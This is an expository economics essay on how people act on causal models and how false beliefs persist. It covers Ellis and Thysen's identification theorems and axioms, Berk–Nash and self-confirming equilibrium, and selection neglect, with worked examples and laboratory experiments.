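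Ellis and Thysen show that a finite number of well-chosen datasets, each with only two actions, is enough, but that number can be large. With two variables between treatment and health, there are three sets to check as possible separators. With twenty, as in some diagrams medical researchers use, there are more than a million, unless the observer can rule most of them out beforehand.

### Theorem 1 and Occam's razor

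Theorem 1 shows exactly how much of the diagram an observer can recover from choices. Two people with perfect diagrams and the same tastes make the same choices from every dataset if and only if they care about the same outcome, recognise the same confounders, and have the same minimal active paths to the outcome from the action and from each confounder. When people generate their own data, there are no confounders, so only the outcome and the minimal active paths from the action need to match.

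Ellis and Thysen describe this as a version of Occam's razor, since the simplest mechanisms a person believes in determine what she does. Consider a doctor who thinks that treatment affects plaque, and that plaque harms health partly by itself and partly by causing tangles. She behaves exactly like a colleague who has never heard of tangles. To predict the effect of plaque, she splits patients with a given plaque status by whether they have tangles, looks up the health rate in each group, and weights each rate by the size of the group. This gives her the overall health rate for that plaque status, which is the figure her colleague used in the first place:

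$$\sum_t q(h \mid t, p)\, q(t \mid p) = q(h \mid p),$$

where *h*, *t* and *p* stand for health, tangles and plaque.

For the same reason, variables that she regards as consequences of the outcome don't affect her choices. An observer therefore learns only the part of her diagram that is relevant to her present options. If both doctors expected a new drug to act on tangles directly, only the one who thinks tangles harm health would want to prescribe it, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this difference from their earlier prescriptions.

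If the data come from elsewhere, the observer also has to look for confounders. Suppose that in the doctor's model, no causal path from treatment to health runs through tangles. To test whether she adjusts for tangles, the observer can use records in which treatment is related to tangles but to no other variable. If she adjusts for nothing, she will be indifferent between the treatments. If she adjusts for tangles, she may prefer one, because treatments with equal overall recovery rates can have different rates among patients with the same tangles status.

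The theorem also lets an observer compare two people's models. One person's model is coarser than another's if her diagram is the other's with some variables deleted. To check this, the observer makes those variables independent of everything else, and so irrelevant, then sees whether the two people favour the same actions. Ellis and Thysen have in mind explanations of the winner's curse, the tendency of winning bidders to overpay, in which bidders ignore the link between their rivals' information and their rivals' bids.

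### Six axioms

Recovering a diagram assumes that the person has one and uses it as the model describes. We can test this assumption using the six conditions on behaviour (axioms) in Theorem 2. A random choice rule has an Endogenous SCR if and only if it satisfies all six.

The doctor who thinks treatment works only through plaque can illustrate them. She now has three treatments to choose from, and her utility from a healthy patient is still 10.

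| Treatment | Patients with plaque | Healthy, without plaque | Healthy, with plaque | Healthy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 20% | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| *b* | 80% | 70% | 30% | 38% |
| *c* | 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

When only *a* and *b* are available, plaque fully accounts for the difference between them, and her predictions are correct. She prescribes *a* eleven times as often as *b*. When *c* is also available, some of her patients with plaque took *c* and did well, so plaque looks less harmful. In equilibrium, 42% of her patients with plaque are healthy, and she prescribes *a* only 5.4 times as often as *b*. Although *c* is the best of the three treatments, she gives it to only about 14% of patients, the same share as *b*, because the two lead to plaque equally often.

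For this doctor, the axioms are as follows:

1. She gives every available treatment to some patients (*full support*).
2. There is a limit to how many times more often she can choose one treatment than another, whatever the menu (*bounded misperception*). With her utilities the limit is *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, which is how strongly she would favour a certain cure over certain disease.
3. Treatment, plaque and health are her only smallest separators, and plaque is adjacent to the other two (*consistent revealed causes*). For other diagrams, it must be possible to arrange the smallest separators in a line from the action to the outcome, each adjacent only to its neighbours.
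4. She prescribes two treatments equally often if they lead to plaque equally often, however else they differ (*indifferent if identical immediate implications*). This is why *b* and *c* get the same share.
5. If plaque and health have the same relation in her data from two menus, then she chooses any two treatments in the same ratio from both, and if the relation is nearly the same, so is the ratio (*Luce's choice axiom given inferences*).
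6. If plaque really does account for all the differences in health between the treatments on a menu, she follows the logit rule with their true expected utilities (*correct predictions logit*). The menu with only *a* and *b* is an example.

The fifth axiom weakens a condition that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under Luce's choice axiom, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options never depends on what else is available. Logit choice with correct beliefs satisfies it, so a correctly informed doctor would keep the same ratio between *a* and *b* after *c* arrived. The plaque doctor's ratio falls from 11 to 5.4 because *c* changes what she infers about plaque. If *c* had followed the familiar pattern, with 70% healthy without plaque and 30% with it, her ratio would have stayed at 11.

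She can also prescribe a treatment more often after another is added to the menu, which cannot happen in any model where tastes vary randomly but don't depend on the menu. But if her causal model includes a direct arrow from treatment to health, she always predicts correctly, and the model reduces to ordinary logit choice.

It is easy to check that the model implies the axioms, but harder to prove the converse. Ellis and Thysen prove it by constructing imaginary twins of the treatments. The twin of *c* leads to plaque in 80% of patients and leaves 42% of them healthy, so the doctor's wrong beliefs about *c* are true of its twin. On a menu with only the twins of *a* and *b*, her predictions are correct, so by the sixth axiom she follows the logit rule.

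The last step is to show that she chooses between *a* and *b* in the same ratio as between their twins. This can be done by combining the originals and the twins in one large menu, then adding more and more treatments for which plaque and health have the same relation as for the twins. By the second axiom, the originals' share of her patients shrinks towards zero, so the relation in her data approaches the one she perceived at the start. By the fourth axiom, she prescribes each original exactly as often as its twin, and by the fifth, both ratios approach those in the small menus. The ratios in the small menus are therefore equal, so her choices follow the logit formula with her mistaken predictions in it.

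### What would refute the model

The model can be refuted only by how a person's choices from different menus relate to one another. Bad decisions, even a long run of them, are not evidence against it. For example, the plaque doctor neglects the best of three treatments, as the model predicts.

Suppose an observer has established from other menus that all her causal chains go through plaque. If she then prescribed *b* and *c* at clearly different rates, she would be responding to something other than plaque, and no diagram of the permitted kind could explain both findings. The same would be true if adding a new treatment changed the ratio at which she prescribed *a* and *b* without changing the relation between plaque and health, or if she misjudged *a* and *b* when only those two were available. In the model, she makes mistakes only where her diagram misdescribes the options.

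The axioms apply to settled behaviour, once the doctor's choices and her data are consistent with each other. A doctor who is still learning could violate any of the last three axioms even if nothing is wrong with her diagram, so an observer who finds a violation needs some reason to think that she has finished adjusting. Ellis and Thysen acknowledged in the original version that the model depends on observing long-run frequencies, and they suggested giving participants in experiments a ready-made dataset instead.

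### Other readings of the model

The equation can also describe a doctor who has no causal theory, only incomplete records. A doctor with one dataset on how treatments affect plaque, and another on how plaque and tangles are associated with Alzheimer's, could combine them in the way Spiegler describes and make the same predictions as the plaque doctor. Ellis and Thysen compare this with the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which relied on evidence that the drug reduces plaque, although there was little evidence about its effect on the disease.

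She may also have a limited memory. A full record of treatment, plaque, tangles and health, each with two possible values, takes 15 numbers. If she thinks that only tangles matter, she needs only six: how often she uses treatment *a*, how common tangles are under each treatment, what share of patients are healthy with and without tangles, and how common plaque is.

A statistician could read the model as a set of regressions in which the person estimates each variable from the ones she believes directly cause it. The model also describes someone who considers every probability distribution compatible with her causal diagram and adopts the one that best fits her data. Under this second reading, her behaviour is a Berk–Nash equilibrium with random errors in choice.

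All these people make the same choices, so we can't tell from prescriptions alone which of them the doctor is. The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct her, because a single table of treatments and recoveries would correct the beliefs of a doctor with incomplete records, but not those of one who is sure that only plaque matters.

### Assumptions open to dispute

Ellis and Thysen assume that the person never reconsiders her diagram, whatever her data look like. They suppose that she formed it earlier, from experience or other data, and they cite the psychologist Steven Sloman's conclusion that causal explanations soon become independent of the data that gave rise to them. This is probably the easiest assumption to challenge. In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) later found that many people reject models that contradict the data.

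Ellis and Thysen justify assuming perfect diagrams not only by correct average forecasts and common practice in economics, but also by noting that many algorithms begin by making a diagram perfect if it isn't already. They also cite experiments in which people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes, and a perfect diagram has exactly one variable without a cause.

Even so, the assumption excludes some ordinary beliefs. A doctor may think that age and treatment both affect health but are unrelated to each other. Her diagram is imperfect because it has two unlinked causes of the same variable. Ellis and Thysen say that their identification method extends to such diagrams, though the work is tedious.

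The restriction to one outcome is mainly for convenience. The results extend to several outcomes if the person thinks each pair has a direct causal link, but Ellis and Thysen leave other cases open. Those cases are common. In Dieter's Dilemma, for example, the person weighs the disease against the cost of the supplement, and her diagram has no direct link between the two. The theorems as stated therefore don't cover the standard example of the feedback they are meant to capture.

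The model also needs a wide variety of menus. Ellis and Thysen assume that every lottery that gives each combination of the variables' values a positive probability is produced by some action. An observer can then always find a menu that breaks one causal link and leaves the rest intact. The proof of Theorem 2 also needs the imaginary twins to be available as real options. The finite version of the identification result requires less variety, but a drug company still can't obtain a treatment under which plaque is unrelated to everything else.

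An experimenter who invents the treatments can do so. Ellis and Thysen's December 2021 slides list experiments as a direction for future research. In the paper, they propose the method as an alternative to surveys that ask people to describe their causal models, and as a way to check whether people act on the models they describe.

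## Missing evidence and misread evidence: two ways a false belief confirms itself

Whether it is reasonable to assume that a doctor never revises her causal diagram depends partly on what she could learn from her records. A false belief can survive because a person never collects the evidence that would refute it, or because she collects that evidence and misreads it. In both cases the belief is self-confirming, meaning that she acts on it and the results don't change her mind. But the two cases have different remedies, and her chances of discovering the mistake herself also differ.

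### Evidence that nobody collects

Suppose an employee never asks for a raise because she believes her manager would fire her for asking. In fact, he would give her one. Her beliefs fit everything she sees, including how he treats people who don't ask. Her only mistake is about how he would respond to her request, which she never sees because she never asks.

Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as a situation in which each player does what is best given his beliefs about the others, and these beliefs are correct in every situation that arises during play. His beliefs about other situations may be wrong, because he never observes anything that contradicts them.

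People can correct some of these errors by reasoning, without new evidence. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) develops a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium in which players also use what they know about one another's payoffs. If the employee knows that replacing her would cost the manager more than the raise, she should doubt that he would fire her.

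A false belief can persist in the same way when no other players are involved. Economists study this with *bandit problems*, named after slot machines, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options and learns about each one only by trying it. Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) applied them to a seller who doesn't know how many customers would pay each price. Even a seller who weighs the value of information perfectly may never find out which price is best.

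Suppose a shop owner can try to sell one item a day for $30, or charge $10 and be certain to sell it. If the local customers are rich, somebody pays $30 on half of all days, for an average of $15 a day. If they aren't, nobody ever pays $30. She thinks the two cases are equally likely, and she values each day's income at 90% of the previous day's.

Let *p* be her probability that the customers are rich. If she charges $30, she makes a sale with probability *p*/2. A sale earns $30 and proves that the customers are rich, so from then on she earns an extra $5 a day, which is worth $45 to her now. Trying again is worth giving up a certain $10 only if

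$$\frac{p}{2}\,(30 + 45) \geq 10, \qquad \text{or } p \geq 0.27.$$

After one day without a sale, *p* falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and after two it falls to 1/5, so she gives up. If the customers are rich, this happens with probability 1/4, and she then charges $10 forever. A more patient owner, who values each day's income at 99% of the previous day's, would give up only after five days without a sale, but this would still happen with probability 1/32 if the customers were rich.

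People can make the same mistake without calculating this carefully. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call it the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. Anyone who repeats what went well and avoids what went badly will correct her overestimates, because she keeps trying the options she likes, but she won't correct her underestimates.

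Suppose a gamble wins a dollar 60% of the time and loses a dollar 40% of the time, and people play until they are behind, then quit permanently. Two thirds of them eventually quit, even though the gamble earns an average of 20 cents a round. With the odds reversed, all of them would eventually quit, so the only lasting mistake is rejecting the good gamble. An observer might conclude that the quitters dislike risk or change, but Denrell and March suggest that this kind of learning can explain the apparent dislike.

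In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the argument to people who choose a disappointing option less often but don't avoid it. They collect less evidence about it, so they correct their underestimates more slowly. Logit choice therefore prevents the effect only in the long run. Ellis and Thysen's model describes the long run, so any false belief in it must come from misreading evidence.

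### The best-fitting wrong model

A person whose model rules out the truth can't learn it, however much data she sees. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) describe a person who has a set of theories about what her actions do and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the long run, she believes whichever theory in the set best fits the data.

Suppose she is sure that a coin lands heads either 70% or 20% of the time, when it is actually fair. She tosses it 100 times and gets 50 heads. A 70% rate makes this result about 800,000 times as likely as a 20% rate does, so she becomes practically certain that the rate is 70%.

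To define the best fit in general, let σ(*a*) be how often she takes action *a*, let *Q*(*y*|*a*) be the true probability that result *y* follows, and let *Q*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*a*) be the probability according to theory θ. The misfit of the theory is

$$K(\sigma, \theta) = \sum_a \sigma(a) \sum_y Q(y \mid a) \ln \frac{Q(y \mid a)}{Q_\theta(y \mid a)}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the theory predicts the results of an action exactly and positive otherwise. The outer sum weights each action by how often she takes it, so a theory can be badly wrong about an action she rarely takes and still fit well.

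In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, she takes only actions that are optimal given her beliefs and believes only the theories with the smallest misfit. It is named partly after Robert Berk, a statistician who studied learning from wrong models in the 1960s. Esponda and Pouzo prove that such an equilibrium always exists, and that if behaviour settles down, it settles at one.

In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. He sells 34 units on average at 2 and only 2 units at 10, so his true revenue is 68 or 20. He thinks that average sales are *a* − *bx*, where *x* is the price, and he is sure that *a* is between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The true values are 42 and 4. The best-fitting line here is the one with the smallest average squared error, and it depends on how often he charges each price:

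| Share of periods at price 10 | Best-fitting line | Predicted revenue at 2 | Predicted revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 − 3*x* | 68 | 100 |
| 1/36 | 40 − 3.33*x* | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 1/2 | 39 − 3.5*x* | 64 | 40 |
| almost 1 | 37 − 3.5*x* | 60 | 20 |

In equilibrium, he charges 10 in one period out of 36 and thinks this is exactly as profitable as charging 2. If he stopped charging 10, he would soon expect that price to bring in a revenue of 100.

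A self-confirming equilibrium is a Berk–Nash equilibrium in which the misfit is zero, so the person predicts perfectly for every action she takes. A model that looks wrong can still have zero misfit. For example, the central bank ignores the public's expectations, but the trade-off it believes in is real as long as those expectations don't change. Esponda and Pouzo show that a bank that understood the role of expectations would end up with the same policy.

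Personal equilibrium is the special case of Berk–Nash equilibrium in which the theories are all the probability distributions that a causal diagram permits. The person gets the best-fitting distribution by putting true frequencies into the prediction formula. For example, the diagram of the doctor who attends only to tangles permits just one recovery rate for patients with tangles, whatever their treatment. The best-fitting rate is 27.5% if she prescribes the two treatments equally often, and 22.5% if she gives *a* to nine patients in ten. Spiegler's trembles add a further requirement, because Berk–Nash equilibrium allows any belief about untried actions that the model doesn't rule out.

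### Would forced experimentation cure the belief?

We can tell missing evidence from misread evidence by imagining that the person has to take the action she avoids many times, while still interpreting the results as before. If the shop owner had to charge $30 for ten more days and her customers were rich, the chance of no sales would be less than 1 in 1,000, and one sale would correct her. If the doctor had to toss a coin for each patient, she would still think that *a* is better by 17.5 percentage points, when the true figure is 10, and seeing a million patients would only make her more certain.

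Forced experimentation can still change what a person does, because it changes the mix of observations that she misreads. If the monopolist had to charge 10 half of the time, the revenue he expects from that price would fall from 66.7 to 40. He would correctly conclude that 2 is the better price, although he would still expect twice the true revenue from 10. Once he could choose freely again, he would charge 2, observations at 10 would make up a shrinking share of his records, and 10 would gradually look attractive again. Forced experimentation can also lead to a worse choice, as with the useless supplement that a person adopts only after trying it by accident.

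How the person experiments also matters. Esponda and Pouzo analyse an instructor who praises or criticises each student's work and then looks at the student's next mark. Suppose marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, each mark is independent of the last, and feedback has no effect. If she praises marks above 60 and criticises the rest, the students she criticises average 52 on the first mark and 60 on the next, while those she praises average 68 and then 60. She overlooks this regression to the mean and concludes that criticism raises marks by 8 and praise lowers them by 8.

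She therefore starts to criticise good work too, and would criticise everyone if that didn't hurt her credibility. If she settles on criticising all work marked below 70, she credits criticism with a gain of about 3 marks and blames praise for a loss of about 15. The gap has grown from 16 marks to 18, so her harsher policy seems even better justified.

Making her praise every mark above 60 again would only bring back her first mistake, but making her toss a coin to decide whom to praise would correct her belief about feedback. The praised and criticised students would both start from an average of 60, and she would see no change in either group. She would still misunderstand why marks vary. The coin toss works because her error about feedback comes from how she chooses whom to praise. The doctor's error is about how the treatment works, so no way of assigning patients would remove it.

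### Revising a model after a surprise

So far the person has kept her model whatever happened. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) lets her replace it when she observes something it rules out. She has fallback beliefs for this case, although she doesn't expect to need them. In a *steady state*, she takes the best action according to her current beliefs, and the results leave those beliefs unchanged.

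One example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn, believing that otherwise the sun wouldn't rise. The sun rises after the ritual whether or not the belief is true, so the tribe learns nothing, although skipping the ritual once would refute the belief. In another example, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects fewer snakes but gets more, because people start breeding them. His model can't explain this, so he revises it and withdraws the bounty. His belief was also false, but it led him to take the one action that could show him it was false.

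Such discoveries are rarer when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose two levers each pay out half the time, but a person is sure that one pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%, without knowing which is which. She pulls the right-hand lever, sees it pay out half the time, and infers that the left one is better. After enough pulls on the left, she infers the opposite, and she keeps switching forever. She experiments constantly, but any sequence of wins and losses is possible whether the left lever is better or the right one is, so she never considers a third theory.

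Halpern and colleagues mention a person who keeps one causal diagram, re-estimates the effects within it, and reconsiders it only when it cannot explain what she sees. In Ellis and Thysen's model, no patient's record is strictly impossible, so a doctor who followed this rule could keep her diagram for life. This gives some support to the assumption of a fixed diagram, but the rule is very lenient, since she would have to accept any coincidence, however unlikely.

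Halpern and colleagues also describe a person who suspects that her model is incomplete but doesn't know what is missing. This suspicion may not help her much either, because she takes an otherwise poor action in the hope of discovering something only if her familiar options look bad. A tribe content with the sunrises that follow its ritual would therefore have little reason to skip it.

### Comparing a model with a rival

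A more demanding person would ask whether another model explains her data better. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba 2021, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026 under a shorter title) studies such a person. She divides the probability of all her data under a rival model by their probability under her own, and switches if the ratio exceeds some threshold above 1, such as 20. She can switch back later by the same rule. Ba says her original model persists if there is some chance that she eventually keeps it for good.

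Ba proves that a wrong model can persist against every rival, including the truth, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that a person using the model might reach and never leave. The person's prior probability on the beliefs that support this equilibrium must also exceed one divided by the threshold, which is 5% if the threshold is 20. Without such an equilibrium, even a high threshold doesn't protect the model, because any lasting misfit builds up until it passes the threshold.

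Ba's main example is an artist who misjudges his own talent. His sales are (effort + talent) × demand, plus noise. His true talent is 1 and true demand is 2. Efforts of 0, 1 and 2 cost him 0, 1.5 and 5, so the best effort is 1. He infers demand from his sales, treating his opinion of his talent as a fact.

| Talent he believes he has | Effort | Average sales | Demand he infers | Effort that now looks best |
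|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (underconfident) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 (underconfident) | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 (overconfident) | 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 (overconfident) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The underconfident artist alternates between efforts of 1 and 2 and never finds a level of demand that fits both, so he eventually switches to a rival model that gets his talent right. The overconfident artist stops making an effort. His belief that demand is 1 then fits his sales perfectly, and he may keep it forever, although he earns 2 when he could earn 2.5. Making him try an effort of 1 wouldn't be enough to correct him, because he would attribute the extra sales to stronger demand and then stop making an effort again. He would also need to consider the rival model, the only one that could explain his sales at both levels of effort.

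This result makes the assumption of a fixed diagram much harder to defend. If the doctor who attends only to tangles gives *a* to every patient, her diagram fits her records perfectly, so no other diagram could fit them better. If she uses both treatments, patients with the same tangles status recover at different rates on each, and a rival diagram with a direct arrow from treatment to health fits better and better. Under logit choice she always uses both. So in Ellis and Thysen's model, a doctor who also considered that rival would eventually abandon any diagram that misled her, unless her records never showed treatment and health together.

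She might never think of the rival model. Halpern and colleagues cite the psychologist Neil Bramley's view that people hold one causal model at a time and change it in small steps. According to Ba, small steps don't protect a wrong model if they can go in any direction, because moving every prediction slightly towards the truth improves the fit. But if a person considers only certain kinds of small change, her model can persist as long as it fits at least as well as the versions those changes would produce. For example, a doctor might revise her view of how harmful tangles are without ever considering that the treatment could work in another way. I think this is the most plausible defence of assuming a fixed diagram. On this view, the diagram stays fixed because the alternatives don't occur to people, not because people are stubborn.

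Considering more alternatives also has risks. If the true model has many unknown quantities, its prior probability is spread thinly over their possible values, so an unlucky run of data can make a person switch to a simple wrong model and get stuck there. An earlier version of Ba's paper shows that even the true model may not persist against unlimited rivals, because some of them will fit the noise.

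A model that fits the data better can also fail to spread because the people who adopt it act worse. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's *Which misspecifications persist?* (2020), each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and models become more common if they lead to better actions.

By that standard, some wrong models would persist. Esponda and Pouzo compare two taxpayers who misunderstand a progressive tax. Suppose the tax on an income of *z* thousand dollars is *z*²/200 thousand. Someone who earns $50,000 pays $12,500, or 25%, but would pay about 50 cents on an extra dollar. One taxpayer thinks everyone pays a fixed share of income, so she expects to pay only 25 cents on that dollar and works too much. The other thinks the tax is a fixed amount plus a constant share of income. He estimates that share from small variations in his own income and gets 50%, so he works exactly as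 much as someone who understands the tax.

A person may also keep her model but trust it less. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes someone who hedges against the possibility that all her models are wrong, and worries less about this when they have explained past results well. Her behaviour can cycle as her confidence rises and falls. A doctor like this could keep the same diagram throughout her career and still change her prescriptions repeatedly.

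## Selection neglect

Selection neglect occurs when a person observes only some cases and treats them as typical of all cases. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, give the example of someone deciding whether to have a child. She can ask parents how happy they are, but people without children can't tell her how happy they would have been with them. If people who expect to enjoy parenthood are more likely to become parents, the answers she gets will overstate how happy the average person would be as a parent.

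In that example, other people's decisions determine which cases she sees. Mutual fund companies likewise tend to advertise only their best-performing funds. In 2009, Koehler and Mercer found that both expert and novice investors failed to account for this, an error the researchers called selection neglect.

A person's own decisions can also affect which data she sees. Barron and colleagues mention research on police forces that learn about crime from their own statistics and forget that they detect more of it wherever they send more officers. A police force that misreads its statistics may change its patrols, and so its next set of statistics, whereas an investor who misreads an advertisement doesn't change what the company advertises next.

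Ellis and Thysen's model comes close to assuming selection neglect. The person in it never asks why her records contain the cases they do, and Ellis and Thysen write that she ignores how her choices affect her data. Predicting selection neglect therefore counts little in the model's favor, but illusion of control, status-quo bias and congruence bias have to be derived from its assumptions. The model does add an account of when ignoring selection leads to mistakes, which depends on the person's causal diagram.

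### Hiring from two groups

Suppose an employer hires from two groups. Half of the people in group A have a degree, compared with 30% in group B. In group A, 80% of people with a degree and 20% of people without one are productive. In group B, 50% are productive, with or without a degree. Half of each group is therefore productive, and the employer has no reason to prefer either group.

His diagram is group → education → productivity. He knows that the groups differ in education, but he thinks that a degree means the same thing in both. To estimate what it means, he looks at all his employees together, so the answer depends on whom he has hired:

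| Share of staff from A | Productive, with degree | Productive, without degree | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Perceived advantage of A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1/2 | 68.8% | 37.5% | 53.1% | 46.9% | 6.25 |
| almost 1 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 38% | 12 |

The more he hires from A, the more valuable a degree looks, and the worse he thinks of B because fewer of its members have one. If he always hired from the group that looked better, almost all his staff would eventually come from A. Under logit choice, with a utility of 10 for a productive employee and 0 for an unproductive one, he settles at hiring about 70% of his staff from A. He then expects 53% of people from A to be productive and 44% of people from B.

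About 80% of the graduates on his staff now come from A. If equally many people apply from each group, A supplies only 62.5% of the graduates among the applicants, so his staff are a poor guide to what a degree means in general. If he noticed this and reweighted his records to match the applicants, he would still see an advantage of 6.25 points for A and hire 65% of his staff from it. Neglecting selection therefore accounts for only about 5 of the 20 points by which he favours A, and the other 15 come from his belief that a degree means the same thing in both groups.

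An employer who was equally careless about selection but compared the groups directly would make no mistake. He would find that half of his staff from each group are productive, whatever the mix, because the people he hires from a group are typical of it. Only the mix of groups among his graduates and non-graduates is unrepresentative. In most research on selection neglect, the problem is more serious because someone with inside information has chosen which cases are recorded, so even a direct comparison is misleading.

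### Bidders who see only what they win

Ignacio Esponda modelled such a problem in 2008. A firm bids for contracts every month and estimates its costs from the jobs it has finished. It wins a contract when its rivals bid higher, which they tend to do when they know the job will be expensive. The jobs it wins therefore cost more than the average job. If it bids lower, it also wins some of the cheaper jobs, so the firm's bids influence its estimate. In Esponda's *behavioral equilibrium*, each bidder bids optimally given the costs it estimates from the jobs it has won, and treats its rivals' bids as unrelated to the cost.

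The clearest example is the buyer described earlier, who bids for objects worth 0 to 100 to the seller and 30 more to her. She knows their average value but forgets that sellers accept low bids only for low-value objects, so she bids 40 instead of 30. Eyster and Rabin built a well-known model of this mistake in 2005.

Now suppose she knows only the objects she has bought. After bidding 40 for a while, she finds that they are worth 50 to her on average. She takes this to be the average for all objects and lowers her bid to 25. The objects she buys at that price are worth 42.5 on average, so she lowers it again, and her bids settle at 20. Both buyers ignore selection, but the first bids too much, at 40, and the second too little, at 20. Each gains an average of 4 per object on offer, when she could have gained 4.5. To predict the direction of the bias from selection neglect, we therefore need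 to know which records a person has.

### Investors who see only what others funded

In Philippe Jehiel's 2018 model, an investor uses records that other people's choices have selected. She forms an impression of a project and looks up how past projects that gave her the same impression turned out, but her records include only projects that somebody funded. Jehiel calls her a naive extrapolator if she takes the success rate in these records at face value.

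Barron and colleagues turned the model into a dice game. Each project has three scores, each a roll of a ten-sided die, and succeeds if they add up to at least 22. An investor sees only one of the scores. Investing costs €1 and a success pays €3.40, so a risk-neutral investor should invest if the chance of success is above 29.4%. The true chance is 28% when the score she sees is 8 and 36% when it is 9, so she should invest only if it is 9 or 10.

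Suppose the other investors see different scores from hers and fund anything from 6 upwards. She is considering a project with a score of 6. Only 15% of such projects succeed, because success requires at least 16 from the other two dice, so both must show 6 or more. The others therefore funded every such project that would have succeeded, but only half of all such projects. Among the funded projects in her records, the success rate is 30%. This is just enough to make her invest at 6, as the others do, so the behaviour is self-sustaining. Naive extrapolators fund half of all projects, when they should fund a fifth.

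Jehiel argues that entrepreneurs may be overoptimistic, without any wish to flatter themselves, simply because they judge their chances by the success rate of the businesses they can see.

The bias disappears if everyone judges projects by the same score. Investors then fund either all projects with a score of 6 or none of them, so any that appear in the records are typical of that score.

Better-informed investors make the bias worse. Suppose one of the other two investors is a robot that sees all three scores and funds only successes. Of every 100 projects with a score of 5, only 10 succeed. If the remaining human funds projects from 6 upwards, he funds 50 of his 100, including the 10 successes, and the robot funds only the 10 successes among its own 100. Our investor sees 20 successes in 60 projects, or 33%, and wants to invest at 5. But if all the humans invest at 5, she sees 20 successes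 in 70 projects, or 29%, which is slightly too low for her to invest. As with the useless supplement, neither always investing nor never investing is stable, and in equilibrium naive investors fund projects with a score of 5 four times out of five.

### The dice game in the laboratory

Barron and colleagues ran the game in Berlin with 192 participants in groups of three. In each of 20 rounds, participants stated for every possible score whether they would invest, and the computer applied these plans to 50 new projects per person. Each participant saw, for each score, how many projects the other two had funded and what fraction had succeeded.

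The experimenters also explained the dice rule, so nobody needed the records. Participants had to answer seven questions about the game correctly before starting, and 91% of them made at most one error. There were four versions of the experiment, with 48 people in each:

| What participants saw | Share of projects that naive extrapolators would fund | Share that a rational investor would fund |
|---|---|---|
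| Projects that others funded, judged by a different score | 50% | 20% |
| Projects that others funded, judged by the same score | 20% | 20% |
| Projects that another participant or the robot funded | 58% | 20% |
| All projects that others faced, funded or not | 20% | 20% |

The results differed between versions as naive extrapolation predicts. People who saw only funded projects were too optimistic, sharing a score removed the bias, and the robot made it worse. This pattern is better evidence than overinvestment alone, since people who simply like gambling would invest too much in every version.

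A second experiment, conducted online, directly accounted for participants' taste for gambling. Participants made one investment decision using records from earlier participants. They also made choices in lotteries that looked almost identical to the investment but had known probabilities. One lottery used the probabilities a rational investor would infer, and another used the success rates in the records. Comparing a person's investment with her choices in the two lotteries shows how naive her beliefs were. The overwhelming majority of participants were at least partly naive.

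In the Berlin game, an investor never saw the results of her own projects. Her choices could affect her later data only by changing what the other two investors learned and did. The game therefore tests feedback through a group, and is weaker evidence about how someone learns from her own past.

### Voting with two computers

Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, let participants influence which outcomes they saw. In each of 100 rounds, a participant and two computers chose between a risky project and a safe one by majority vote. The risky project paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad. The safe one paid a known amount between 1.25 and 4.75 that changed every round. Participants learned whether the risky project was good only if it won the vote. The experimenters did not tell them that one risky project in four was good, or how accurate the computers were.

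For 68 participants, the computers voted at random. For the other 66, each computer voted for the risky project whenever it was good and a third of the time when it was bad.

A participant's vote matters only if the computers vote differently from each other. Informed computers never do this when the risky project is good, so the risky project is bad whenever her vote is decisive. She should therefore always vote for the safe project. She can learn this without working out any probabilities, by looking back at the rounds in which her vote was decisive and seeing that the risky project never turned out well.

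A naive participant instead looks at every risky project that won the vote. Suppose she votes for the risky project whenever the safe one pays less than *t*. With informed computers, the share of good projects among those she sees is

$$\frac{3}{3+t}.$$

At *t* = 3 this share is one half, so the risky project seems to be worth 3 on average, and a naive, risk-neutral participant should vote for it whenever the safe one pays less than 3. With random computers, she sees the true rate of one in four, and her threshold is 2. Informed computers should thus raise her threshold from 2 to 3. For a participant who understands selection, they should lower it to 1, which means never voting for the risky project.

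The feedback here dampens her mistake. Her extra votes for the risky project let through only bad projects, so the share of good projects among those she sees falls from 75% at *t* = 1 to 37.5% at *t* = 5.

About four in five participants kept the same threshold for the last ten rounds. Their average threshold was 1.90 with random computers and 2.29 with informed ones. The informed computers therefore shifted thresholds in the naive direction, but by well under half the predicted amount. Most people dislike risk, which lowers both averages.

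Their stated beliefs were also mostly naive:

| With informed computers | True rate | Rate in the projects they saw | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project is good | 26% | 56% | 48% |
| Risky project is good when own vote decides | 0% | 56% | 45% |

Only three of the 66 gave a correct explanation of how to vote.

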